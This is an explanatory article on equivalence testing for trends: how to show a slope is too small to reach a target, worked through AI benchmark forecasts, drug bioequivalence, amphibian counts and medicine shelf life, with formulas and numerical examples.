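# Equivalence testing for trends in AI forecasting and capability evaluation

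## What it takes to show that a trend is too small

An equivalence test is a statistical test for showing that an effect is too small to matter. An ordinary significance test can't do this, because it is designed to show that an effect exists. Drug regulators have long used equivalence tests to check that a copy of a drug acts like the original. The tests also work on trends, for example to show that an animal population is holding steady. An analyst checks whether measurements over time rule out every slope steep enough to matter, such as any that would reach a target by a given date.

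Researchers track progress in artificial intelligence (AI) by drawing lines through the scores of successive models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test problems. People usually argue about how fast the line rises, but sometimes they claim that it is rising too slowly. They might claim, for example, that language models are not on course to match the best human forecasters, or that progress has stayed below the rate at which a developer promised to take extra precautions. Neither a flat-looking chart nor a finding that the trend is "not significant" establishes such a claim.

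### A slope and its standard error

In a hypothetical case, a benchmark score is 50 today, and someone claims that models will not reach 62 within three years. To reach 62, the score would have to rise by four points a year. This is the required slope, the smallest slope that would take the score from its present level to the target by the stated date. The evidence is a record of dated past scores.

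The analyst first fits a straight line to the data. The standard method, least squares, minimizes the sum of the squared vertical distances between the line and the data points. The slope of the line is the estimated change in the measure per unit of time, here in points per year.

With different luck the slope would have come out differently, because each score contains some noise: a model has a good or a bad run, or a batch of questions happens to suit it. Imagine rerunning the same years many times, with the same underlying trend and fresh noise. The fitted slope would vary from rerun to rerun, and the standard error is the typical size of that variation. Nobody can rerun history, so the analyst estimates the standard error from the scatter of the points around the line. In the simplest case, where the errors of different points are independent of each other, the formula is

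SE = s / √Σ(tᵢ − t̄)²

where s is the typical distance of a point from the line, tᵢ the date of each measurement and t̄ the average date. Less scatter makes the standard error smaller. So do more points and a longer record.

A confidence interval is the estimated slope plus or minus a multiple of the standard error. For a 95% interval, the multiple is about two (1.96 with many data points, more with few). Over many studies, 95% of intervals built this way contain the true slope. The interval can also be read as the set of slopes that a test on the same data would not reject.

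An ordinary significance test starts from a null hypothesis, an assumption that the analyst tests against the data. For a trend, the null hypothesis is usually that the true slope is zero. The p-value is how often noise alone would then produce a fitted slope at least as steep as the observed one, in either direction. If the p-value is below 0.05, the analyst by convention rejects the null hypothesis and calls the trend significant. The 95% interval for the slope excludes zero exactly when the p-value is below 0.05, so checking the interval gives the same result.

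### Why "no significant trend" proves little

Suppose we have two data sets for the invented benchmark, a steady one whose scores lie close to the fitted line and a noisy one whose scores scatter widely. Both lines have the same slope, well under four points a year, and neither slope differs significantly from zero. The steady set is compatible only with slopes below four, while the noisy set is compatible both with a benchmark that has stalled and with one that reaches 62 on schedule. A careless summary would report "no significant trend" for both and miss this difference.

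A nonsignificant result can come from a flat trend or from poor data, and a high p-value does not distinguish between them. As Halsey explained in *Saying 'no' with confidence* (2025), a p-value is calculated by assuming that the null hypothesis is true, so it cannot also measure how likely that hypothesis is. A test's power is the probability that it detects an effect of a given size when the effect exists. Poor data lower the power, which makes a nonsignificant result likely even when there is a trend, and with three noisy points the result will nearly always be nonsignificant.

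Even a long record may still lack the power to detect a trend. Amphibian breeding populations vary enormously from year to year, and *Long term amphibian monitoring at wetlands lacks power to detect population trends* bases its conclusion on 24 years of continuous trapping data for six species at seven wetlands. A manager who found "no significant decline" in such counts would have learned very little about whether the animals were declining.

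Researchers often treat a nonsignificant result as evidence of no effect. Fidler and colleagues (2006) surveyed articles in two conservation biology journals and found that, of those that tested null hypotheses, 63% made this mistake and only 8% reported statistical power. In *Nonsignificance misinterpreted as an effect's absence in psychology*, Murphy, Merz and colleagues (2025) examined the discussion sections of 599 psychology articles from 2009, 2015 and 2021. They estimated that between 76% and 85% of articles that discussed a nonsignificant finding interpreted it as no effect, and that only 4% to 8% explicitly raised the possibility that the study had missed a real effect. They had expected the mistake to become less common over those years, but the change was nonsignificant, which does not show that the rate stayed the same.

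### Reversing the null hypothesis

An equivalence test puts the burden of proof on the person who claims that an effect is small. Its null hypothesis is that the effect is large enough to matter, so rejecting it shows that the effect is small. The analyst sets the threshold for "large enough to matter" in advance, as a number called the equivalence margin. With few or noisy data points, the analyst will usually fail to reject the null hypothesis and has to leave the question open.

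The standard version is two one-sided tests, or TOST, which Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, sets out for psychologists comparing group averages. It carries over to slopes without change. Write b for the estimated slope and Δ_L and Δ_U for the lower and upper margins. There are two null hypotheses, that the true slope is Δ_L or lower and that it is Δ_U or higher, and the analyst calculates one statistic for each:

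t_L = (b − Δ_L) / SE  and  t_U = (b − Δ_U) / SE

Each statistic is the distance between the estimate and a margin, measured in standard errors. The ordinary significance test uses the same fraction with zero in place of the margin. At a 5% error rate and with plenty of data, the analyst rejects the lower null hypothesis if t_L is at least 1.645 and the upper one if t_U is at most −1.645. An analyst who rejects both can conclude that the slope lies between the margins.

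Both tests reject exactly when the 90% confidence interval, which runs from b − 1.645 SE to b + 1.645 SE, lies wholly inside the margins. *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results* (Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner, 2026) therefore treats the interval and the pair of tests as two forms of the same decision. The error rate is still 5%, even though the interval is 90% rather than the usual 95%. A true slope outside the margins lies beyond only one of them, so a false claim of smallness requires a mistaken rejection on that side, which happens at most 5% of the time. For the same reason, running two tests requires no correction for multiple testing.

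When a target lies in one direction, the analyst needs only one of the two tests. Someone who asks whether a benchmark will reach 62 does not need to rule out a collapse in the scores, so the analyst can drop the lower test and keep the upper one, with the required slope as the margin. The upper confidence bound, which is the largest slope that the test does not reject at the chosen one-sided error rate, must then fall below four points a year. The one-sided version also needs a smaller sample. In *Equivalence Testing and Interval Hypotheses*, a chapter of his online textbook, Lakens calculates that a 90% chance of rejecting effects of half a standard deviation when the true effect is zero requires 88 people in each group for the two-sided test and 70 for the one-sided test.

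The steady data set passes this test and the noisy one fails it. From the steady set, we can reject slopes of four points a year or more at a 5% error rate. We cannot conclude that the benchmark has stopped improving, because the test does not rule out smaller slopes and scores may well still be rising slowly. For this reason, Lakens wants authors to report the margin along with the result, even in an abstract. Without it, readers cannot tell how large a trend "no meaningful trend" rules out.

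### From drug trials to amphibian counts

Equivalence testing draws on an older idea, that a difference can be detectable and still too small to matter. In *Testing the Approximate Validity of Statistical Hypotheses*, Hodges and Lehmann (1954) made this point by distinguishing statistical significance from material significance. They modified the usual tests so that the null hypothesis was that two averages differ by no more than a stated amount, rather than that they are equal. Researchers in pharmacology later reversed this, so that the null hypothesis was a difference at least as large as the stated amount.

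Makers of a generic drug have to show bioequivalence, roughly that their product delivers the drug into the body as the original does. Many analysts used to run an ordinary test for a difference and accept a nonsignificant result as evidence of equivalence, provided that the study had enough estimated power (usually 0.80) to detect a difference that mattered. Schuirmann (1987) compared this method with TOST in *A Comparison of the Two One-Sided Tests Procedure and the Power Approach*. Under the older method, a good product can fail because the trial was very precise, since even a trivial difference then comes out significant. Under TOST, more precision makes a good product more likely to pass.

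According to Tomek and colleagues, two drugs count as bioequivalent today if the whole 90% confidence interval for the ratio of the new drug's average to the old one's lies between 0.80 and 1.25. The limits are reciprocals, so it makes no difference which drug is the numerator. *Addressing Power of Equivalence Tests for Statistical Fairness Assessments* later used the same range as a margin for judging whether machine-learning models in healthcare are fair.

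Dixon and Pechmann (2005), in *A statistical test to show negligible trend*, applied the method to ecology, where the claim at stake is often that a population is stable. They worked with a log-linear slope, which means fitting the line to the logarithm of the population size. A constant slope b on that scale is a constant percentage change, and after T years the population has multiplied by e^(bT). It doubles when bT equals the natural logarithm of 2, about 0.693. For a doubling time of 20 years, then,

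b = 0.693 / 20 ≈ 0.0346 a year

or growth of about 3.5% annually. A slope of −0.0346 halves the population in the same time. Dixon and Pechmann proposed these two values as margins, so that a trend counts as negligible if the population would need more than 20 years to double or halve. Their looser alternative, ±0.0693, corresponds to 10 years. Both margins are two-sided, as suits a claim of stability: growth would refute it as surely as decline.

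They tried the test on four amphibian populations and found significant evidence of no trend, meaning a slope inside the margins, in one. For the other three, the test could not rule out a slope outside the margins, but this does not show that those populations were growing or shrinking. The paper's supplement, *SAS program code to estimate regression slopes and then test equivalence*, contains yearly counts of breeding females for two salamander species and the program for the calculation. The program estimates the slope with a model that lets each year's error depend on the previous year's, then computes one t statistic for each margin, as above.

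### Reading the two tests together

A significance test and an equivalence test on the same slope have different null hypotheses, so an analyst who runs both may reject both nulls, either one alone, or neither.

| | Data rule out the required slope | Data do not rule out the required slope |
|---|---|---|
| **Slope differs significantly from zero** | There is a trend, and it is too slow to reach the target (or points downward) | There is a trend, and it may be fast enough |
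| **Slope does not differ significantly from zero** | Any rise is too slow to reach the target; there may be none (the steady set) | Undecided: both no rise and a sufficient rise remain possible (the noisy set) |

A trend can be both significant and too small, as in the top left position. People sometimes find this paradoxical, but it happens when the data are precise and the true trend is a slow rise. Lakens's chapter gives a numerical example, using a difference between groups instead of a slope. Two groups of 15 people differ by 0.32 points in their average mood rating, and the margins are half a point either way. The 90% interval runs from −0.99 to 0.35. It contains both zero and the lower margin, so the result is undecided. With 200 people in each group and the same averages and spread, the interval shrinks to between −0.498 and −0.142. The difference is now significant (p = 0.003),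 and the interval falls just inside the margins, so the difference is also too small.

In the top right position, the analyst may also want to know whether the trend is certainly fast enough. This requires testing the null hypothesis that the slope is no greater than the required slope, which the analyst can reject only if the interval lies entirely above four points a year. Lakens calls this a minimum-effect test. Ecologists have considered a similar test. Dixon (2008), in *A statistical test to show negligible trend: Reply*, discussed a proposal by Camp and colleagues to test for "ecologically meaningful" trends, with negligible ones as the null hypothesis. Statisticians have since combined minimum-effect tests with TOST in a procedure called three-sided testing. According to *TST Tutorial*, it controls the false positive rate across all the tests without reducing the power of the equivalence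 test, so an analyst who does not know in advance what the result will be has little reason to leave out the extra test.

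## Setting the required slope before looking at the data

The required slope is the equivalence margin for a claim about reaching a target. The formula is

required slope = (target − present level) / time left

In the running example, the rise from 50 to 62 in three years gives 12 / 3 = 4 points a year. The division is trivial, but the analyst has to choose a target, a date, a starting level and a scale. Modest changes to the first three already move the margin a long way:

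| Target | Starting level | Years left | Required slope (points a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 62 | 50 | 3 | 4 |
| 65 | 50 | 3 | 5 |
| 62 | 53 | 3 | 3 |
| 62 | 50 | 2 | 6 |
| 62 | 50 | 6 | 2 |

### Target, date and starting level

A target is easiest to defend when it means something outside the data, such as the score of human experts on the same questions. Targets on a composite index are harder to defend. The research organization Epoch AI publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines scores from many benchmarks into one number per model. Epoch AI describes an ECI value on its own as abstract, so for each benchmark it plots the expected score for a model with a given ECI. An analyst can choose a benchmark score that matters and use the curve to find the corresponding ECI value.

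The date should come from the claim. A later date lowers the required slope, which makes it harder to rule out. Someone who claims that models won't reach 62 within three years needs evidence against slopes of four or more, while the same claim for twelve years needs evidence against slopes of one or more. Claiming that models will never reach 62 requires ruling out every positive slope, which the data will rarely support unless scores are falling.

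The latest score is the simplest choice for the starting level, but also the noisiest. If a lucky run produced a 53 when the underlying level was 50, the required slope would come out as three instead of four. The height of the fitted line at today's date is usually better because it averages over all the scores. The highest of several noisy scores tends to overstate the level, even when the claim is about the best model available. Since all these levels come from the data, the analyst can fix only the rule for calculating the level in advance. The next section deals with the level's uncertainty.

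### The scale

The same progress can be a straight line on one scale and an exponential curve on another. METR, which evaluates AI models, reports each model's time horizon, the length of task that the model completes half the time. Task length is measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. In *General capability*, Lewis (2026) compared these horizons with the share of METR's tasks that each model completed. He found that the logarithm of the horizon was nearly linear in that share, with the horizon doubling for about every six percentage points. Fairly steady gains in the share therefore appear as exponential growth when the horizon is plotted in hours.

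The choice of scale can reverse the result of a test. Suppose a time horizon has doubled every year, from 1 hour to 2, 4, 8 and 16, and the question is whether it will reach 64 hours in two more years. In hours, the required slope is (64 − 16) / 2 = 24 a year. The least-squares line through the five points rises by only 3.6 hours a year, with an upper confidence bound of about 5.5, so the test rules out the required slope. In doublings, reaching 64 hours takes two in two years, or one a year, which is the slope so far. An analyst working in hours would report that the target is out of reach, while one working in doublings would report that the series is on schedule.

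The first analyst has fitted a straight line to a curve. The first and last points lie above the line and the three in between lie below it, which is a sign of curvature. This pattern is easy to spot in five clean points, but noise often makes it hard to see.

The running example is much less sensitive to the choice of scale. Growth of four points a year gives 54, 58 and 62, while constant percentage growth to the same target (about 7.4% a year) gives 53.7, 57.7 and 62. The choice hardly matters here as long as the past scores also lie in a narrow range. It matters a great deal when the target is several times the present level, or when scores approach a ceiling and have to flatten.

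Lewis argues more broadly that AI capability has no good vertical axis. A higher benchmark score usually indicates a better model, but equal increases in score need not be equal increases in capability. He points out that Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of 293 minutes and its successor, Opus 4.6, had a time horizon of 719 minutes. If capability were proportional to minutes, that single update would be a bigger advance than the whole history of computing up to Opus 4.5.

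Lewis applies the same objection to ECI. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which sets out the method behind the index, assumes that a model's accuracy on a benchmark rises roughly linearly with its capability, except near the floor and the ceiling. This gives an S-shaped curve that can be shifted or stretched for each benchmark but always has the same basic shape. Lewis doubts that benchmarks in chess, science and programming all share one shape. Without that assumption, the index can rank models but cannot measure the distances between them.

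*AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* had already warned against extending trend lines on most benchmarks, because the choice of tasks stretches some parts of the scale and compresses others. The warning applies less to time horizons, which the paper describes as a natural unit, and to Brier scores (the mean squared difference between forecast probabilities and outcomes), whose units come from forecasting itself.

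One reply is to repeat the analysis on other scales. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers represent AI capability, used three. It set a threshold of 12 points on ECI, then found the values at the same percentile of its data on two other scales: 94.7 points on an Elo scale, which rates models by their results against each other, and 5.0 points on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. Two of its main results kept their sign on all three scales. This supports the direction of those results, but an equivalence test also depends on the trend's size, and a change of scale can move a trend across the margin without changing its sign. Lewis guesses that ECI's apparent acceleration in 2024 would survive a different curve, but he would not count that as confirmation, because benchmarks changed along with the models and the data can hardly separate the two.

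His objection weakens a claim about reaching a target less than a claim about how much better models have become. Whether a model scores above 62 depends only on order, so stretching or compressing the scale doesn't change the answer. Equal intervals matter only for the assumption that progress will continue in a straight line. The analyst therefore needs a scale on which the trend is straight, even if nobody can say how much capability one point represents. Earlier benchmarks of the same kind can suggest one. If they don't, a cautious analyst can name two plausible scales in advance, convert the target and the starting level to each, and claim that progress is too slow only if the test rules out the required slope on both.

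### Margins chosen after the data

An analyst who has already seen the result can usually find a margin that passes. Suppose the upper confidence bound is five points a year. The test fails at a required slope of four. Cutting the deadline from three years to two raises the required slope to six, and the test passes on the same data. Raising the target from 62 to 66 instead would also make it pass. Either change would be easy to justify. But the 5% error rate assumes that the margin does not depend on the data, so it does not hold when the analyst picks a margin because it passes.

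In trend analyses, the data are especially likely to influence the choice of required slope, because past scores are often public before anyone thinks of testing them. Registering a plan does not help much if its author has already studied those scores. It is safer to calculate the slope from the target and date given by the person who made the claim.

If nobody set a margin in advance, the analyst can still report an exclusion bound, the smallest margin that the data would support. The analyst finds it by inverting the test, which means running it at every possible margin and taking the smallest at which it rejects. For a one-sided test on a slope, the exclusion bound is the upper confidence bound.

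In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) report null results by giving the smallest effect their data exclude. They studied the effect of replacing the language model that scores a research pipeline's proposals with a newer version. To test whether differences in knowledge explained the disagreement between the two versions, they gave both the same facts. The gap between the versions changed by 0.060 standard deviations (95% interval −0.039 to 0.158), and they state that equivalence testing excludes effects of 0.143 or larger. That would be an unlikely margin to choose beforehand, and it is in fact the upper end of the 90% interval, since the 95% interval implies a standard error of about 0.0503 and 0.060 + 1.645 × 0.0503 is about 0.143. "Exclusion bound" is a good name for this figure because it leaves readers to judge whether 0.143 is small.

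*Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (Ferrara, 2026) also reports a bound instead of a nonsignificant difference. Ferrara altered language models' internal computation and asked them whether anything had changed. Over 11,216 paired trials, their answers separated altered from unaltered runs with an AUROC of 0.5007. (AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen altered run scores higher than an unaltered one, counting ties as half, so 0.5 is guessing.) The equivalence test puts the models' advantage over guessing below 0.15 percentage points.

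Statisticians disagree about how much to rely on such a bound. *Equivalence testing with data-dependent and post-hoc equivalence margins* (Koobs and Koning, 2026) discusses two objections. Campbell and Gustafson observed that the data reject the hypothesis at the bound by construction, so the rejection is no achievement. Ng argued that an identical repeat of the experiment would reject the same hypothesis only half the time, since the second bound is as likely to fall above the first as below it.

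Koobs and Koning think both objections judge the bound as if it were a test, and they would rather judge it by what it guarantees. If the analyst fixes the error rate at 5% beforehand, the true effect lies below the reported bound with at least 95% probability over repeated studies. If a larger effect also means a larger loss, the actual loss is at most the loss calculated at the bound, with the same probability. A test at a fixed margin is enough only for someone whose decision depends on that one value.

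A claim with a target and a date depends on one required slope, so the fixed test suits it well. Readers with other dates in mind can calculate their own required slopes and compare them with the bound, so it makes sense to report it alongside the test result.

The guarantee holds only if the analyst sets the error rate before seeing the data. An analyst can easily break this condition by looking at the 90%, 95% and 99% bounds and then picking the most convenient. Koobs and Koning address this with e-values, measures of evidence whose average is at most one when the null hypothesis is true. Rejecting at a 5% error rate then requires an e-value of at least 20. The analyst may choose the error rate after seeing the data, but the guarantee is weaker. The ratio of the actual error probability to the chosen rate is at most one on average, rather than for each choice separately.

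The bound also becomes looser. For a slope with normally distributed error and a known standard error, the simplest kind of e-value puts the 5% bound at least 2.45 standard errors above the estimate, compared with 1.645 for the ordinary bound.

### A threshold that moved

*AusClinBench* (Epstein, 2026) documents a late change of threshold in unusual detail. The benchmark's 142 questions cover rules that Australian clinicians must follow, such as those on which medicines the government subsidizes. Its threshold is for accuracy rather than a slope, but the problem is the same. Before running any model, Epstein wrote down a rule based on the leading model's 95% confidence interval for accuracy. Models would fail if the whole interval lay below 90% and pass if it lay above. If the interval included 90%, the benchmark would need more questions.

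In the first release, in July 2026, the leading model's interval lay entirely below the threshold, so the verdict was "fail". On 7 September, when later results were already known, Epstein raised the threshold from 90% to 95%, arguing that an error rate of one in ten was too high for clinical rules. By the October release, the leader was GPT-6 Astra Pro, a model he had added in September. It answered 127 of 137 scored questions correctly, or 92.7%, with an interval from 87.1% to 96.0%. This interval includes both 90% and 95%, so the verdict is undecided under either threshold. Raising the threshold made "fail" easier to reach, so it did not cause the change from "fail" to undecided.

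The new threshold could still change the outcome. Epstein calculates that if the leader kept scoring 92.7%, about 350 questions would put its whole interval below 95%, and models would fail under the new threshold. With about 475 questions, the interval would be above 90%, and the same model would pass under the original threshold. The new threshold also makes errors in the answer key matter more. If two of the leader's correct answers turned out to be wrong, its interval would run from 85.3% to 94.9%, which is a "fail" at 95% but undecided at 90%. Epstein discloses the sequence of events and that a "fail" verdict would continue the project.

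He notes two further weaknesses in the rule. The leader is the highest of 28 noisy estimates, so luck has probably helped its score. The rule also sets no maximum number of questions, so repeatedly checking the verdict as questions are added would inflate the rule's error rate.

### Testing again at every release

Trend claims are open to the same kind of repeated checking, because each new model adds a point to the chart and an analyst can rerun the test until it passes. Suppose the true slope is exactly four points a year, so any claim that it is smaller is false. A single test will wrongly support that claim 5% of the time. With four tests spread evenly over the growing data, this happens at least once about 12% of the time, and with five tests about 13%. These repeated-test rates are lower than they would be if each test used fresh data, because successive tests share most of their points.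 With no limit on the number of tests, a false claim eventually becomes almost certain.

Medical trials have the same problem, because researchers want to stop early if a treatment clearly works. Their usual remedy is a group-sequential design. The analyst fixes the number of tests (called looks) in advance and replaces the multiplier of 1.645 with larger ones, chosen so that all the looks together have a 5% error rate. Two common sets of limits, named after the statisticians who proposed them, have these multipliers for four looks:

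| Look | Pocock | O'Brien–Fleming |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.07 | 3.47 |
| 2 | 2.07 | 2.45 |
| 3 | 2.07 | 2.00 |
| 4 | 2.07 | 1.73 |

At each look, the analyst multiplies the standard error by the multiplier and adds the result to the estimated slope. If the sum is below the required slope, the analyst can stop and claim that progress is too slow. Otherwise the analyst waits for the next look. If the sum is still not below the required slope at the fourth look, the question stays open.

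With a standard error of one point a year, for instance, a single test at a margin of four requires an estimate below 2.36. Pocock's limits require an estimate below 1.93 at every look. The O'Brien–Fleming limits require one below 0.53 at the first look but only below 2.27 at the last, which is close to the single-test limit. The required slope should stay at four at every look, because recalculating it from each new score would let the noise in that score move the margin.

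These multipliers assume that each look adds the same amount of information, which for a slope means the same increase in 1/SE². With evenly spaced, independent scores, this information grows roughly with the cube of the record's length, so it builds up slowly at first. For a ten-year record, the four looks should come at about 6.3, 7.9, 9.1 and 10 years, and yearly looks from the beginning would be mostly wasted effort. An analyst who can't arrange this can divide the 5% equally among the looks, which is valid for any timing and gives a multiplier of 2.24 for each of four looks.

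AI models are released at irregular times, so it may be impossible to fix the number of tests in advance. A confidence sequence gives bounds that all hold simultaneously with 95% probability, so the analyst can test after every release and stop whenever the bound falls below the required slope. Koobs and Koning extend their e-values to this case. The bounds in a confidence sequence are wider than those from a single test, so an analyst who can commit to a few test dates will usually do better with group-sequential limits.

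## Calculating the bound on the slope and on the date

Suppose the benchmark in the running example has 12 quarterly scores, the first from 2.75 years ago and the latest from today. The fitted line rises by 1.5 points a year and stands at 50 today, and the scores typically lie about 3 points from it. The required slope is still 4 points a year, enough to reach 62 in three years.

### The slope

The first step is to measure the scatter of the scores around the line:

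s = √( Σeᵢ² / (n − 2) )

Here eᵢ is the vertical distance of a score from the line and n is the number of scores. Least squares fits the line's height and slope to these same scores, which makes the distances slightly too small, so the divisor is n − 2 rather than n. In the running example, s is 3 points.

The standard error also depends on how widely the dates are spaced. For n scores at equal intervals of h years,

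Σ(tᵢ − t̄)² = h² n(n² − 1) / 12

For 12 quarterly scores this comes to 8.94, so the standard error is 3 / √8.94 = 1.00 points a year. (This assumes independent errors, which is often unrealistic for successive model releases.)

The upper confidence bound is

U = b + k × SE

where b is the estimated slope and k is 1.645 with plenty of data. With few scores, s is itself a rough estimate and may be too small by luck, so the analyst takes a larger multiplier from the t distribution with n − 2 degrees of freedom. For 12 scores, k is 1.812 and the bound is 1.5 + 1.812 × 1.00 = 3.32 points a year. This is below four, so the test rejects the required slope.

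The test statistic for the required slope is

t = (1.5 − 4) / 1.00 = −2.49

A t distribution with 10 degrees of freedom has 1.6% of its probability below −2.49, so p is about 0.016. *Equivalence testing for standardized effect sizes in linear regression* (Campbell, 2022) gives the same formulas for regressions with several predictors, where each extra predictor reduces the degrees of freedom by one.

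Suppose the benchmark had only six scores, one every half-year, with the same slope and scatter. The sum of the dates' squared deviations from their mean falls from 8.94 to 4.375, and the standard error rises to 1.43. The multiplier also rises, to 2.132, because only four degrees of freedom remain. The bound is 4.56 and p is about 0.08, so the test no longer rejects a slope of four. An analyst who used 1.645 as the multiplier would get a bound of 3.86 and wrongly reject it.

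Neither record shows that scores are rising, because both 90% intervals include zero. The interval runs from −0.32 to 3.32 with 12 scores and from −1.56 to 4.56 with six. York University's *Negligible Effect Testing (Equivalence Testing)*, a short guide for psychologists, recommends reporting the estimate with its confidence interval and explaining the choice of margin. For the 12 scores, an author could write that the slope is 1.5 points a year (90% interval −0.32 to 3.32), compared with the four points a year needed to reach 62 in three years.

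### The level three years from now

The slope test assumes that today's level is exactly 50, but 50 is an estimate from a line fitted to noisy scores. To allow for this, the analyst can test the height of the line at the deadline instead of its slope. The null hypothesis is then that the underlying level in three years will be 62 or higher.

The line reaches 50 + 3 × 1.5 = 54.5 in three years. Shieh (2024), in *The Extended Anderson and Hauck Tests and Sample Size Procedures*, gives the standard error of a fitted line at any chosen point x:

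SE(x) = s √( 1/n + (x − t̄)² / Σ(tᵢ − t̄)² )

The first term under the root is the uncertainty about the average height of the line. The second is the uncertainty about its slope, which grows with distance from the middle of the record. The deadline is 4.375 years from the middle, so the standard error is

3 × √(1/12 + 4.375² / 8.94) = 4.47 points

and the upper bound is 54.5 + 1.812 × 4.47 = 62.6. This is above 62, so the test does not exclude the target. The p-value is about 0.06.

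The slope test had effectively put the upper bound at 50 + 3 × 3.32 = 60.0. The gap between the two bounds is larger than uncertainty about today's level alone would produce. Over three years, the error in the slope contributes 3.01 points to the standard error, and the error in today's level contributes 1.63. If the two errors were uncorrelated, they would combine to 3.42. The combined standard error is larger because the two errors tend to have the same sign. When recent scores are high by chance, they raise the end of the fitted line and also make it steeper.

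Campbell objects to margins calculated from the data, because a hypothesis must be about the unknown true values. His example is a margin set as a multiple of the observed standard deviation, though he expects this mistake to matter little in practice. It would matter a lot in the running example. If an analyst divided the distance from the fitted level to 62 by three and then tested that required slope as though it were a fixed number, a 5% test would wrongly exclude the target about 12.5% of the time when the true level at the deadline was exactly 62. Campbell's remedy is to redefine the quantity being tested so that the test accounts for its uncertainty, which is what testing the projected level does.

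### A single future score

Even if the underlying level stays below 62, a single score may still reach it by luck. A bound for one future score has to include the scatter of individual scores around the line, which adds 1 under the root:

SE = s √( 1 + 1/n + (x − t̄)² / Σ(tᵢ − t̄)² )

This gives 5.39 points and an upper bound of 64.3. More data would not remove the extra term. Even if we knew that the line reached exactly 54.5, the upper bound for a single score would be 54.5 + 1.645 × 3 = 59.4.

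| Quantity | Estimate | Standard error | Upper bound | Value to exclude | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slope (points a year) | 1.5 | 1.00 | 3.32 | 4 | 0.016 |
| Underlying level in three years | 54.5 | 4.47 | 62.6 | 62 | 0.06 |
| One score in three years | 54.5 | 5.39 | 64.3 | 62 | 0.10 |

The choice among these depends on the claim. A forecaster should test the slope if the claim is about a rate, such as "this benchmark is improving by less than four points a year", because such a claim doesn't depend on the starting level. If the claim is about what models will be able to do by a certain date, the forecaster should test the projected level. If one published result will settle a bet, the forecaster should use the bound on a single score.

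The claim in the running example is that models will not reach 62 within three years. If "reach" refers to their underlying ability, the test on the level applies, and the 12 scores narrowly fail to support the claim. They do support the narrower claim that scores on the benchmark have been rising by less than four points a year.

Many forecasts depend on the best of several results, which is harder to bound than a single result. Suppose again that the line is known to reach 54.5. One model tested at that time has about a 0.6% chance of scoring 62 or more, but the chance that at least one of ten such models does so is about 6%. The forecaster therefore needs to know how many attempts will count.

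### The date of crossing

The crossing date is the date at which the fitted trend reaches the target. The best estimate is the remaining distance divided by the slope, or 12 / 1.5 = 8 years from today. Its uncertainty is awkward to calculate because the slope is in the denominator, so the crossing date goes to infinity as the slope approaches zero.

The delta method, the usual shortcut for the error of a ratio, ignores this. It assumes that the effect of a small change in the slope can be extrapolated to large changes. In the running example, it gives a 90% interval from 3.4 years ago to 19.4 years from now. The early end makes little sense, and the late end is misleading because the data don't limit how late the crossing could be.

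Fieller's method, named after the statistician Edgar Fieller, avoids the division. For every possible date, the analyst tests whether the line could be at exactly 62 on that date, then keeps all the dates that the test does not reject. Write d for the number of years from the middle of the record to the date in question, and D for the distance from the average score to the target. A date stays in the set if

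(D − b·d)² ≤ k² s² ( 1/n + d² / Σ(tᵢ − t̄)² )

The left side is the squared gap between the line and the target on that date, and the right side is the largest squared gap that noise could plausibly produce.

A least-squares line always passes through the average score at the average date. In the running example, the average date is 1.375 years ago, so the average score is 50 − 1.375 × 1.5 = 47.94, and D is 14.06. Putting in the numbers and collecting terms gives

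1.058 d² + 42.19 d − 195.3 ≥ 0

This holds when d is at least 4.19 or at most −44.07. If we count from today instead of from the middle of the record, the set contains every date at least 2.8 years from now and every date more than 45 years ago. The past dates come from lines that slope downward and passed 62 as they fell, and a forecaster can ignore them.

The earliest future date is 2.8 years away, just inside the three-year deadline. The test on the projected level uses the same bound on the line, so it failed for the same reason. There is no latest date because the data are compatible with a flat line, which never reaches 62. Fieller's method gives a latest date only if b is greater than k × SE, that is, if a one-sided test shows that the slope is above zero.

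A steeper slope would give a latest date, but it might be far away. If the line rose by 2.5 points a year and everything else stayed the same, the best estimate would be 4.8 years and the 90% set would run from 2.2 to 21.3 years. A symmetric "plus or minus" cannot describe this range because it extends much further above the estimate than below it.

### How long a medicine keeps

Drug manufacturers use the same bound to set a medicine's shelf life. They store several batches, measure them at intervals and fit a line to the results. The manufacturer has to show that the average quality does not fall below a fixed limit before the shelf life ends.

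Regulators and industry agree on the rules through the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH). The statistics used to be in a guideline called Q1E, which the ICH has merged with related documents into a single guideline, Q1. The draft of Q1, published in the United States as FDA's *Q1 Stability Testing of Drug Substances and Drug Products* (2025), describes a method based on the earliest time at which the 95% confidence limit for the average meets the acceptance limit. The confidence limit is one-sided if quality can fail in only one direction. The ICH has since adopted a final version with several changes, according to *ICH adopts Q1 guideline on stability testing* (2026), a report from RAPS, a professional society for regulatory affairs.

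Suppose a tablet starts with 100% of its stated dose, loses 0.2 percentage points a month, and must not fall below 95%. The fitted line crosses 95% after 25 months. If the manufacturer has six measurements over 18 months, with a scatter of half a percentage point, the lower confidence limit crosses 95% after 20 months, and this becomes the shelf life. The same calculation gives the earliest date in Fieller's method. Noisier data would shorten the shelf life, just as they would bring forward the earliest date at which a benchmark might reach its target.

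A product often has several batches and several properties that can deteriorate. By default, the manufacturer must use the shortest shelf life estimated for any batch or property. If a statistical test justifies combining the batches into one estimate, the shelf life can be longer.

The rules also limit how far the line can be extended past the data. Under Q1E, even a chemical product with favorable results could have a shelf life of at most twice the period of long-term data, and at most 12 months beyond it. By that standard, the 2.75 years of scores in the running example would support a projection of one year, not three.

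The draft Q1 explains why such caution is needed. Extrapolation assumes that the product will keep changing in the same way, and measurements can check this only for the period they cover. Many chemical properties have good reason to follow a straight line, because the reaction runs at a constant rate. The FDA document does not assume this for biological products or recommend the ordinary extrapolation procedure for them. It also warns against fitting a straight line to data that have leveled off, because the later points can tilt the line and make the estimated shelf life too long.

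### How many scores the test needs

The standard error falls quickly as a record gets longer. With evenly spaced scores, r of them a year for L years, it is approximately

SE ≈ s √(12 / r) / L^(3/2)

so it shrinks with the length of the record to the power of three halves. A longer record has more scores, and they are also further from the middle, where they say more about the slope.

Extending the running example from 12 quarterly scores to 24 would reduce the standard error from 1.00 to 0.35. Testing twice as often over almost the same period would also give 24 scores, but would reduce the standard error only to 0.71, assuming the additional errors are independent. Waiting usually improves precision more than testing more often does.

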